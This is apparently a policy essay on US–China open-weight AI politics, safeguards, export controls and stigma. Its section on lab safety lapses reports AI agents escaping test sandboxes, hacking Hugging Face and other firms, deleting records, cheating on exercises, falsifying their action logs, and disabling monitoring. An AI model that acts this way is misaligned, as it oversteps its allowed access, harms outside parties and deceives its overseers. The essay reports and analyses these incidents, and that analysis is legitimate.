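Some signatories, such as Mozilla and the Linux Foundation, supported openness long before it was profitable, but Microsoft, which organized the letter, did not. In 2001 its chief executive, Steve Ballmer, called the open-source system Linux "a cancer," though the company now praises the open-source pioneers of the 1980s. The signatories also don't always practice openness themselves. Google and OpenAI keep their best models closed, and Nvidia keeps proprietary much of the software that ties programmers to its chips.

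Artzi (2026) complains in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that self-interest "from all sides" has largely taken over the debate. Anthropic's claims about safeguards may still be true, and so may the letter's claim that defenders need open models.

Lambert observes that developers have a reason to exaggerate their models' abilities, while competitors have a reason to exaggerate the risks, and he wants governments to build the capacity to test models independently. In July the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 and found it well behind the frontier in hacking. The result helped neither Moonshot's marketing nor competitors who wanted the model to look dangerous.

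## American open models as a national asset

The July letter was titled *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. Three years earlier, few people in Washington would have linked the two, because officials mostly discussed open weights as a way for dangerous technology to escape. By late 2026, the Treasury Secretary and the chairmen of the two House committees that had investigated Airbnb were asking for more American models that anyone could download.

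### From proliferation worry to policy goal

In June 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta about the leak of its first Llama model, citing the risk of fraud, malware and harassment. That autumn, Elizabeth Seger and colleagues argued in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that some models likely to arrive soon might be too dangerous to publish, at least initially. In his October 2023 order on AI, President Biden told the Commerce Department to study the question. The department reported in July 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions and advised the government to keep watching.

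California came closer to acting with SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to guard against catastrophic misuse and to be able to shut their models down. *House AI Task Force Signals Bright Future for Open Source, Little Tech*, published by From the New World, calls the bill a de facto ban on open-source AI. That is an overstatement, since the final text required a shutdown only of copies the developer still controlled. But developers did fear liability for what others did with their weights. Academics, startup founders and politicians from both parties opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

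Competition with China then became an argument for open American models. In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers with ties to the Chinese military had adapted Llama for intelligence work. Days later, Meta opened Llama to American defense agencies and argued that the United States should want its open models to beat China's. In July 2025, six months after DeepSeek released R1, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan said that America needed "leading open models founded on American values." It added that such models could become global standards and so had "geostrategic value."

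OpenAI released gpt-oss two weeks after the plan. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, welcomed the prospect of the world building on American open technology "based on democratic values." The phrase describes where the model comes from, and perhaps how it answers questions about subjects such as Tiananmen Square. It does not limit who benefits, because the license lets anyone use the model, including an authoritarian government.

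Lambert's ATOM Project, short for American Truly Open Models, began the same week with the more practical argument that researchers and startups build on whichever open models are best, and that those were increasingly Chinese. Lambert wanted an American lab with more than 10,000 advanced chips devoted to open models. Later that month the National Science Foundation and Nvidia promised $152 million to the Allen Institute for AI, where Lambert worked, for models whose training data and code would also be public.

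Private companies have since spent far more. *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Reflection signed a $6.3 billion computing deal with SpaceX and agreed to supply models to the Energy Department and the Pentagon. *英伟达重金力捧！“美版DeepSeek”即将发布开源模型* (董) says that Nvidia put $800 million into Reflection, and that either side can cancel the SpaceX deal with 90 days' notice after the first three months. Nvidia also publishes its own Nemotron models. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief, released a model called Inkling in July.

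Reflection released Beam on October 5. In the company's own tests, Beam scored about as well as Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had already replaced with GLM-5.3. *Nvidia-backed startup Reflection is set to shake up AI race* (Olson, 2026) described the model as a challenge to the American AI giants as well as to China. Talk of national leadership tends to leave out Reflection's rivalry with other American companies.

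The government has so far offered more encouragement than money. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that more American open-source AI was key to countering China (Revell, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*, 2026). That month a House subcommittee approved the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, which would have the Commerce Department identify and address barriers to using American open models (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee*, 2026). In November the House chairmen went further, asking President Trump to give open-weight developers access to federal computing and to direct agencies to use their products (The Jerusalem Post, *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*).

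### Who uses which models

| Measure | Chinese models | American models | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of Hugging Face downloads | 17.1% | 15.8% | August 2024 to August 2025 | Meinhardt and colleagues |
| Share of new adapted models on Hugging Face, by origin of the base model | 63% | Not stated | September 2025 | Meinhardt and colleagues |
| Share of downloads from the leading site for open models | 41% | Not stated | Year before the November 2026 House report | Bot Mutiny |
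| Most text processed on OpenRouter | Top three places | Not stated | October 2026 | The Jerusalem Post |
| Place of the most used American open model on OpenRouter | – | Sixth (Nemotron) | Early October 2026 | Forlini |

Nobody can count how much a model is used, because companies that run it on their own machines don't report their use. A firm may download Qwen once and use it to serve a million customers, while an automated testing system may download the same file every night. The 17.1% and 41% figures may also come from different counting methods, so they are poor evidence of how fast the Chinese share grew.

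OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use many companies' models, measures use more directly, but it doesn't count companies that buy directly from a model's maker or run models themselves. 董 reports that open models sometimes account for most of the use on such platforms, but only a small share of what businesses spend on AI. Chinese models therefore clearly lead among open models, but this doesn't show that they do most of the AI work in American companies.

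Price is the best-known reason for choosing Chinese open models, but their range of sizes also matters. Alibaba offers Qwen3 in versions from 0.6 billion to 235 billion parameters, so a customer can pick a small one and train it for a single repetitive job. Airbnb uses an adapted Qwen to summarize about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash told the House committees that it had "non-trivial" deployments of 25 Chinese model families, but it counted any family with at least $5,000 in computing costs, according to Bot Mutiny.

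Chinese licenses also became more permissive. Meinhardt and colleagues note that Alibaba had limited some versions of Qwen 2.5 to research, and that DeepSeek had restricted large-scale commercial use of V3. Qwen3 and R1 came with standard licenses that allow almost any use. Meta's Llama license requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission, though very few companies are that large.

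Open-weight models from any country have an advantage in reliability. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* points out that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were unavailable worldwide for 18 days in June, after the Commerce Department restricted them. A customer running GLM-5.2 on its own servers did not face this risk. On December 2, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, citing lower costs across industries (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

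### The consistency problem

If Beam were as good as GLM-5.3 at building exploits, nobody could recall it either, even though Reflection is based in New York. A rival army could also download it, just as Chinese researchers downloaded and adapted Llama.

The Open-Source AI Leadership Act would require the Commerce Department to assess foreign adversaries' models for weak safeguards and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, according to the Office of Rep. Gabe Evans. The department would also compare American open models with those models on adoption, cost, capabilities and performance. But the office's summary mentions no assessment of whether an American open model could help someone make a nerve agent.

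OpenAI handled the problem better. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Eric Wallace and colleagues at the company described training a version of gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking before the model's release. That version stayed below OpenAI's threshold for high risk. They also reported that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological abilities available in open models but would not advance them substantially.

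The open models in that comparison came from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. OpenAI was in effect arguing that its release added little danger because Chinese labs had already published similar models. That is a fair argument about marginal risk, and it also applies to Beam if Beam only matches GLM-5.2. But the Action Plan asks for *leading* open models. A model that clearly beat every Chinese one at hacking would add the same danger that officials attribute to Z.ai, without drawing attackers away from anything safer.

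### Why nationality might still matter

One reply is that a buyer can't rule out hidden behavior in a model, and that an American company is less likely to sabotage American customers. This supports the fourth charge, that a developer answers to the Chinese government. The argument has some force because planted triggers are hard to find, but it depends on where the buyer lives. Documents leaked in 2013 indicated that the US National Security Agency had weakened an encryption standard used around the world, so a Brazilian ministry might worry about American models too. Both buyers would have something to inspect if developers published their training data and code, which the Allen Institute does but OpenAI did not do for gpt-oss.

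Another reply concerns dependence on a rival state. It also belongs with the fourth charge, because it assumes that Beijing could use a company's market position, but it doesn't bear on whether the company is careless. Users depend mainly on future versions of the models. If Beijing restricts those, R Street Institute argues, an American open ecosystem could become the only option that neither government controls. That would be true only if Washington never restricted American open models, and the June shutdown gives foreign customers some reason to doubt that it will hold back. Singapore's national AI program chose Qwen3, a Chinese model, as the base for its main language model.

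The argument from legal accountability applies more broadly. American courts can order Reflection to hand over its test records, pay damages or stop selling a product. They would have great difficulty enforcing such orders against a company in Hangzhou. This difference supports the complaint about weak safeguards, because a developer that fears a lawsuit has a reason to test. It also supports the complaint about copying, because a court could hear the evidence. But the argument would favor a developer in Canada or France almost as much as one in New York.

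Accountability helps least against the charge that releasing a model is irreversible. The prospect of liability may stop a developer from publishing a dangerous model, but no judge can order strangers who have downloaded it to delete it. Hidden behavior and dependence have no bearing on this charge.

### When a model stops being Chinese

*House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* (Jones, 2026) reported that the House investigation began in April with letters asking Airbnb and Anysphere, which makes Cursor, why they had chosen Chinese models. The committee chairmen were reacting partly to Airbnb's chief executive saying his company was "relying a lot" on Qwen, according to the Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). Anysphere is the harder case because it sells a Chinese model as its own.

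Moonshot, in Beijing, trained the base model, which already had a broad command of language and code. Anysphere, in San Francisco, adjusted Moonshot's weights through further training and sold the result as Composer 2, keeping the new weights private. Whether Composer 2 is still Chinese depends on the objection being raised, because much of what it can do comes from Moonshot's training, while much of its skill as a programming assistant comes from Anysphere's.

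| Complaint | When it stops applying to Composer 2 |
|---|---|
| User data reaches China | Once Anysphere or an American host runs the model |
| Weak safeguards | Once Anysphere has tested and repaired them |
| Irreversible release | It applies to Moonshot's base model, not to Composer 2 |
| Copying | Never, if Moonshot trained the base on Claude's answers |
| Hidden behavior | No known amount of further training guarantees it |
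| Dependence | Once Anysphere can get an equally good base elsewhere |

Officials have struggled to write a single test for whether an AI system is American. In February 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for federal agencies, drafted a contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, that defined American AI systems as those "developed and produced in the United States." The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) pointed out that the clause did not explain what counted as "produced." Another firm, Baker Botts, thought the distinction might be unworkable, and its *GSA's New AI Clause* gives the example of an American company's model that uses data labeled in Kenya, open-source parts from several countries and chips made in Taiwan.

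The draft also banned AI components developed by non-US entities, which would have excluded Composer 2. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, a revised version calls for contractors to maximize their use of models that American companies have "developed, managed, and operated," and deals separately with incidental foreign components such as open-source ones. Anysphere manages and operates Composer 2 but only partly developed it, and the base model is more than an incidental component.

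Evans's bill would count open models that "U.S. persons" developed and made available, and exclude those from companies under a foreign adversary's control. This leaves a gap for American models built on Chinese ones. In November 2025 the San Francisco startup Deep Cogito advertised a new model as the best open-weight one by an American company, though it had built the model on one from DeepSeek. The Commerce Department could end up promoting a model like that while warning the public about the model it was built on.

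Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's legal duties for its changes if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. Regulators can apply this rule without deciding the model's nationality. For most of the complaints in the table, a buyer would learn more from a record of the base model and the company's changes than from a national label. The chairmen's proposed bill of materials could provide that record.

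### Objections from opposite directions

Some critics want no country to publish the most powerful models. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has compared releasing the weights of large models to selling nuclear weapons at Radio Shack, an electronics chain. On this view, an American open model is worse than a Chinese one if it is more capable. These critics avoid the consistency problem but face a practical one. If only American developers held back, attackers would still have Kimi and GLM, so the critics need an agreement that also binds China, like the treaty Scher and colleagues propose. China's draft export rules suggest that Beijing might accept some limits, though for its own reasons.

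The R Street Institute objects to attaching national labels to open and closed models. It describes open and closed releases as engineering and distribution choices, "not national allegiances," and argues that restricting one model does little to contain a capability. Its main evidence is that two security firms, Vidoc and Aisle, used older open models on the same software as Mythos Preview and got comparable results within weeks. Searching software where flaws have already been found is easier than searching software where nobody has found any, so the evidence is weaker than the institute suggests. The institute also calls for a competitive American open ecosystem, which is hard to reconcile with its objection to national labels.

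The July letter avoids the issue by not mentioning China. It praises open weights as a source of American leadership, but its signatories include Mistral, the Japanese company Sakana AI and DoorDash, with its 25 Chinese model families. Chinese state media objected to Evans's bill more directly. Global Times' *Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks* (2026) said Washington tends to turn technology into a geopolitical battleground. The criticism is reasonable, but the Chinese government is doing much the same with its own open models.

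## How safety lapses at leading Western labs have been treated

Supporters of American open models argue that American courts and regulators can hold the developers accountable. That claim was tested in practice in 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta each acknowledged that its models had broken into other organizations' computers during testing.

A company that has a safety lapse can face scrutiny, a sanction or stigma, or any one of them without the others. Scrutiny is attention, such as an investigation or a week of bad headlines. A sanction is a penalty, such as a fine or an order to stop selling. Stigma is a discrediting label attached to the company itself, which makes people distrust its next product before they examine it. For example, a restaurant can pay a fine for a dirty kitchen and be full again the next week, or lose its customers over a rumor that no inspector confirmed.

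### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI announced on July 21 that an AI agent had escaped from an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). Early accounts described one or two agents, but an outside review found about 700, according to *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (Washington Examiner, 2026).

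Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, carried out that review with a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research. In July, OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking exercises, some of which were accidentally impossible to solve. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Most of their joint effort went into cheating on the exercises. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scoring worked. Some joined the attack even though they recognized that it was outside their task. The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the records that the investigators evaluated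 contained successful falsifications, all of them small in scale.

The reviewers disclosed the limits of their work. They spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the dates they could examine and could redact anything not already public. They did not cover earlier incidents in training or a later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. A commenter on LessWrong, a discussion site that also carries *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, criticized OpenAI for "demanding these extremely restrictive terms for access" and then taking credit for the investigation's independence. The criticism is fair, but no Chinese lab is known to have let outsiders read so much about one of its failures.

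### Incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google

Anthropic searched its own records after OpenAI's announcement. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, which Anthropic published on July 30, 2026, disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems. The company found a fourth incident in August while assembling records to share with METR, then searched about 481 million more records and found nothing as serious.

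In all four cases, Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in a contractor's test environment had left the model connected. The company first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that their surroundings were simulated. In September it withdrew that explanation and said it now thought the models had tended to misread evidence that the systems were real, and had been willing to do harm to finish a task.

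The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5, which published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then got into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but wrongly assumed that the company was part of the exercise, and deleted some of the company's records. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment and no coordination between agents, which makes these incidents less alarming than OpenAI's in that respect. But Anthropic's pre-release tests gave no indication that they might happen. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. METR has agreed to investigate independently, with access to confidential material.

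Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident, which Britain's AI Security Institute reported in August. Testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and it took unauthorized actions there.

Meta and Google confirmed similar cases. CNN covered Meta's case in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026), and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

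### Grok and the missing safety reports

xAI's lapses happened in public and harmed people directly, but the federal government continued to treat the company as a supplier. In July 2025, xAI's Grok chatbot posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. Within a week, the Defense Department announced a contract with the company worth up to $200 million. Around the new year, users had Grok make sexualized images of real people without their consent. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked the chatbot. California opened an investigation on January 14, 2026, and 35 state attorneys general wrote to the company nine days later, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*. The week California opened its investigation, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that the Pentagon would put Grok on military networks.

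Leading labs have also released models with late or missing safety reports. In 2025, Google published its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro several weeks after making the model available, and xAI took more than a month to publish one for Grok 4. The same year, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a report, saying it was not a frontier model. Sixty British legislators accused Google of breaking its Seoul pledge, but none of the three companies was penalized.

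California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has made some of these promises enforceable, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026) covers an early test of the law. A watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had violated it with GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI denied. Even the maximum fine would be trivial for a company of OpenAI's size.

### What followed the break-ins

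Fifteen Republican attorneys general ordered OpenAI to preserve evidence about the Hugging Face attack, a step that usually comes before a lawsuit. Park, writing for the news site Forkast, noted that the White House was seeking voluntary cooperation the same day. One of the officials said the coalition was demanding accountability, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's press release *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

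California went further on November 16, when Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI for misleading the public about safety and for creating a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that endangers the community. Bonta wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the practices he considers risky. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable." OpenAI replied that the suit seemed to single it out for a problem that every major lab had identified. The objection has some merit, since Anthropic's models also got into several organizations. But OpenAI's agents coordinated in the hundreds and tried to falsify records, which could justify dealing with OpenAI first.

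Four days earlier, Public Citizen and other nonprofits had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, asking a court to block further development of the most advanced models, Claims Journal reported. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals in Congress that would let the government block dangerous models. One would also make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. None of the three has become law.

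Some of the pressure came from inside the companies. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, warning that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81*. People usually make that charge against the challenger labs. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken."

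The clearest penalties so far are ones OpenAI imposed on itself. In August it announced a two-week pause in some of its training. The company reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it then stopped training and testing its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. Twelve days is a long time for a company in a close race, but because OpenAI imposed the pause itself, it could also decide when to end it.

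### The restriction on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The harshest federal action against a leading lab came before any of these incidents were public. On June 12, 2026, three days after Fable 5's release, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to immediately cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) note in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that Washington had put export controls on AI chips before, but never on an AI model.

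Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government had not explained its concern in detail. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, which amounted to asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws. After examining a demonstration, it said the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models, such as GPT-5.5, could also find them. It argued that applying this standard to the whole industry would stop nearly all new releases. It repeated its view that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set by statute.

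That is Anthropic's account of evidence the government has not published. Still, the AI Security Leaderboard tests support part of it, because they found no jailbreak for Fable 5 that worked on most dangerous requests. The government could reasonably reply that a narrow jailbreak matters more in a very capable model than a broad one does in a weak model. But if jailbreaks that expose only minor flaws were enough for an export ban, several American companies should have received one.

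The department withdrew the controls on June 30, and the models came back the next day. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes a post in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the result a "fragile truce."

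OpenAI faced delay as well as Anthropic. The White House asked it to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at first, Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* pointed out that American labs might now be slowed by restrictions that their Chinese rivals did not face. Z.ai took advantage of this by releasing GLM-5.2 the day after the order and advertising access without borders. It can't have built the model in response to the order, but the timing gave it very good publicity.

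### The claim of leniency

China's commerce ministry called the Homeland Security order against DeepSeek "discriminatory," Zhang (2026) reported in *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban*. The timing gives this complaint some force. Homeland Security issued the order, which stated that DeepSeek's models "may contain malware," on July 24, three days after OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI's models had just carried out an attack, and there is no public sign that a federal agency removed them in response.

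The wording used for the two companies also differed. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) treated the Hugging Face attack as evidence that no lab could guarantee that its agents would stay contained. That is probably accurate, but it also presents one company's failure as an industry-wide problem, which the House committee's 2025 report did not do for DeepSeek.

A defender of the government can argue that the order was mostly about data reaching China, and that a break-in during testing at OpenAI doesn't create that danger for an agency using ChatGPT. This rebuts the comparison on data, but not on malware or hidden faults in a model, where the evidence against OpenAI was worse.

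Washington has not been lenient with Anthropic either. In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the Defense Department labeled it a supply chain risk, partly under the same 2018 law that Homeland Security later used against DeepSeek. Anthropic had refused to drop its limits on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge temporarily blocked much of this in March. In the case that most resembles DeepSeek's, then, the government punished a lab for keeping a safety rule rather than for a safety lapse. Meanwhile, DeepSeek escaped a sanction that many people expected. Four days after the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic, Awesome Capital's *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek* (2026), a blog post apparently copied from a news report, said that officials had declined to add DeepSeek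 to their trade blacklists.

Before the California suit, at least eight states had sued OpenAI over harm that ChatGPT allegedly did to users, Boone reported. In its complaint, Florida accuses the company of gross negligence and of an "insatiable quest to win the AI arms race," according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. The leniency claim therefore fits the White House's response to the July break-in much better than it fits American government as a whole.

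### The price of disclosure

Defenders of the leading labs say these labs' failures are better known because the labs publish more. There is good evidence for this. A lab that doesn't search its records can't report the incidents in them, and Anthropic probably would not have found its fourth incident if it hadn't been preparing records for METR.

Disclosing problems can also hurt a company. California's complaint cites OpenAI's October report that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and the company's later research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Bonta also argues that OpenAI's lack of transparency hides the full extent of the problem. A lawyer advising another lab might conclude that OpenAI would have been safer disclosing less.

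METR's investigators wrote that they too had been aware that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in. They said this had affected some judgment calls in drafting and redaction, though they stood by their conclusions. Even the best public account of the attack may therefore be a little kinder to OpenAI than it would otherwise have been.

But the labs did not disclose everything freely. Hugging Face had detected the attack and investigated it with GLM-5.2, so OpenAI could not have kept it secret for long. A company that publishes first also gives the first explanation, and Anthropic's explanation turned out to be too favorable to Claude. More than a month after the attack, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), in Fortune, still listed things that OpenAI had not revealed.

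The public has heard of so many American incidents because of disclosure, but that doesn't show whether officials responded to them more gently than they would have to incidents at a Chinese company.

### How much would be visible in China

The American break-ins happened during internal tests, often with safeguards switched off and in one case with a model Anthropic had never released. Open weights don't help outsiders find incidents like these, because examining Kimi K3 doesn't let anyone outside Moonshot see what its agents did during training.

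Mandatory incident reports would not reveal much either. Under rules in force since November 2025, Chinese companies must report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, but those reports are not public. SB 53 also sends incident reports to a state office without publishing them, and it covers only a narrow range of events. The larger difference is that American labs face journalists, departing employees and plaintiffs' lawyers who can force the release of documents. A Chinese company whose systems were broken into by a Chinese lab's agents might keep quiet to avoid embarrassing a national champion.

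Two Chinese lapses did become public. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found that anyone on the internet could open a DeepSeek database containing users' chat histories. DeepSeek closed it after Wiz contacted the company. The second case is closer to the American ones. In a technical paper on an agent called ROME, researchers connected with Alibaba reported that during training the agent had used company hardware to mine cryptocurrency and had connected to an outside computer, without being instructed to do either. They deserve the same credit for publishing this as Anthropic does. The ROME incident led to no known official action in China or the United States.

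Two cases can't show how many others there were. Suppose a lab had four serious incidents, each with an independent 10% chance of becoming public. The chance that outsiders would hear of none is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. If each incident had a 90% chance of becoming public, that chance would be 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. A clean public record is therefore strong evidence of few serious incidents at an open company, but very weak evidence at a secretive one.

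Chinese labs may have had fewer incidents than American labs. They have less computing power, so they can run fewer agents at once, and until GLM-5.3 their models were less able to break into well-defended systems. Outsiders have no good way to check the true number.

### Speed, legal form and permanence

| Measure | Stated reason | Timing | Legal form | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
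| Restriction on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | National security; a jailbreak, as Anthropic understood it | 3 days after Fable 5's release | Export control order | Withdrawn after 18 days |
| OpenAI's training pauses | Its own incidents | From about 4 weeks after the July disclosure | Company decision | Ended |
| California's suit against OpenAI | Misleading the public, endangering it | About 4 months after the disclosure | Civil lawsuit | Undecided |
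| Texas's ban on DeepSeek devices | Data and Chinese influence | 11 days after R1's release | Governor's order | In force |
| Homeland Security order on DeepSeek | Data, Chinese law, possible faults | 18 months after R1's release | Procurement order | In force |

Officials moved quickly against DeepSeek, before it had done anything comparable to the Hugging Face attack. The White House confirmed a National Security Council review eight days after R1's release, according to Inside Global Tech. But the fastest measure was against Anthropic, which received a letter on a Friday evening and had to comply that night. DeepSeek has more procedural protection under the 2018 procurement law, which lets a company object before an order and appeal afterward.

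The treatment differs most in how long the restrictions last. Anthropic was able to work with the Commerce Department until the department withdrew its order. The Commerce Department's own ban on DeepSeek, which began on March 18, 2025, still has no end date in the records of Global Trade Alert, which tracks trade restrictions. The first order under the 2018 law, against the Swiss company Acronis, was also indefinite, according to Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025). The law requires officials to review such orders every year, but a review can only help a company that is able to change what officials object to, and DeepSeek can't change Chinese law.

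Long-lasting measures do not always cost a company the most money. DeepSeek probably earned very little from American civilian agencies, so losing them hurt its reputation more than its finances. OpenAI still has its federal customers, but if California wins its case, a court could make OpenAI give up far more in profits than any American measure has cost DeepSeek.

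## Whether stigma follows conduct, openness, size or nationality

Even if DeepSeek fixed every jailbreak, it would still face the main official objection, because it would still be a Chinese company. In *Stigma* (1963), the sociologist Erving Goffman used the word for an attribute that deeply discredits whoever has it. He thought a stigma attached to what people are, such as their nationality, is harder to lose than one attached to what they did.

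*Stigma Management in International Relations* (Adler-Nissen, 2014) applies Goffman's theory of stigma to states and describes four steps: labeling, stereotyping, separating "us" from "them", and loss of status and discrimination. DeepSeek has been through all four in Washington. Officials labeled it a threat, and the House Select Committee stereotyped it by assuming that its answers serve Beijing. The committee chairmen contrasted "Communist AI models" with American ones, and agencies removed DeepSeek's products. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (Mercer, Spillard and Martin, 2025) notes that the US Navy banned the app on "security and ethical" grounds, which combines a moral judgment with a fear of spying.

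A bad grade alone is not a stigma in this sense. Adler-Nissen gives the example of an index that ranks countries by perceived corruption, which labels countries and affects how much aid they get but does not make them outcasts. The Future of Life Institute's F for the French company Mistral is the same kind of label.

Stigma also requires an "audience of normals", Adler-Nissen's term for the group that tries to impose it. That audience is divided over Chinese AI. Australia banned DeepSeek's products from government systems, and the Czech cybersecurity agency issued a warning about them. But most American AI labs signed the July letter, which *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites on the drawbacks of restricting Chinese models.

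### How Chinese officials and companies respond

Ayşe Zarakol's *After Defeat* (2011) studied Turkey, Japan and Russia, whose elites came to accept the Western view that their countries were backward and chose policies meant to shed the label. Adler-Nissen asks what happens when a state resists, and describes three responses:

- A state can accept the label and reform, as West Germany did after the Second World War.
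- It can reject the label, agreeing with the standard but denying that it is any worse than its accusers. Her example is Austria, which other European governments shunned in 2000 after a far-right party joined its government.
- It can turn the label into a badge of pride, as Cuba did.

The Chinese government mostly rejects the label without challenging the standard behind it. Chan quotes the foreign ministry's complaint about "the politicizing of science, technology, economic and trade issues." The commerce ministry's claim that American companies had distilled Chinese models is a clearer example, because the accusation matters only if improper copying is wrong. Moonshot doesn't challenge the standard either, but denies that it distilled Kimi K3.

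Z.ai's advertising for GLM-5.2 and President Xi's speech in Shanghai treat openness as a source of pride. They present open release as generous, while American critics object that it is irreversible.

Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's curbs on offensive hacking also suggest some quiet acceptance. Adler-Nissen expects powerful states to ignore shaming more easily than weak ones, and Beijing may likewise be able to ignore it more easily than companies that need foreign customers. *Stigmatisation in international relations*, a study of Russia and the West, adds a fourth response, evasion. That may describe DeepSeek, which did not return the Future of Life Institute's questionnaire or immediately comment on the federal ban.

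### What counts as a double standard

An official applies a double standard by treating one of two cases more harshly when they are alike in every respect that matters to the official's stated reason. A difference matters if it changes how much harm is likely or who could prevent it, and if the official would count it the same way if the two countries changed places.

| Charge | Relevant differences | Is nationality relevant? |
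|---|---|---|
| Weak safeguards | What the model can do, and how easily it gives dangerous help | No |
| Irreversible release | Whether the weights are public, and what the model can do without its refusals | No |
| Copying | How the developer got the answers | No, though courts can reach a domestic company more easily |
| Answering to the Chinese state | The state's legal powers, and whether the developer keeps access to users | Yes, but less once users run the weights themselves |

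A government applies a double standard if it calls publishing weights reckless when a Beijing lab does it but a sign of leadership when a New York lab publishes an equally dangerous model. Banning DeepSeek's app while allowing ChatGPT is consistent if the concern is data reaching China.

Where a model runs can matter more than who made it, even for censorship. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) put 100 questions on subjects sensitive in China to DeepSeek-R1 and several other models, most of them Western. R1's answers differed clearly from the other models' answers, but answers from a copy of R1 hosted on Amazon's cloud service did not. This doesn't rule out problems in the weights, because CrowdStrike found R1's politically triggered coding flaws in a downloaded copy.

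### Four explanations and eight cases

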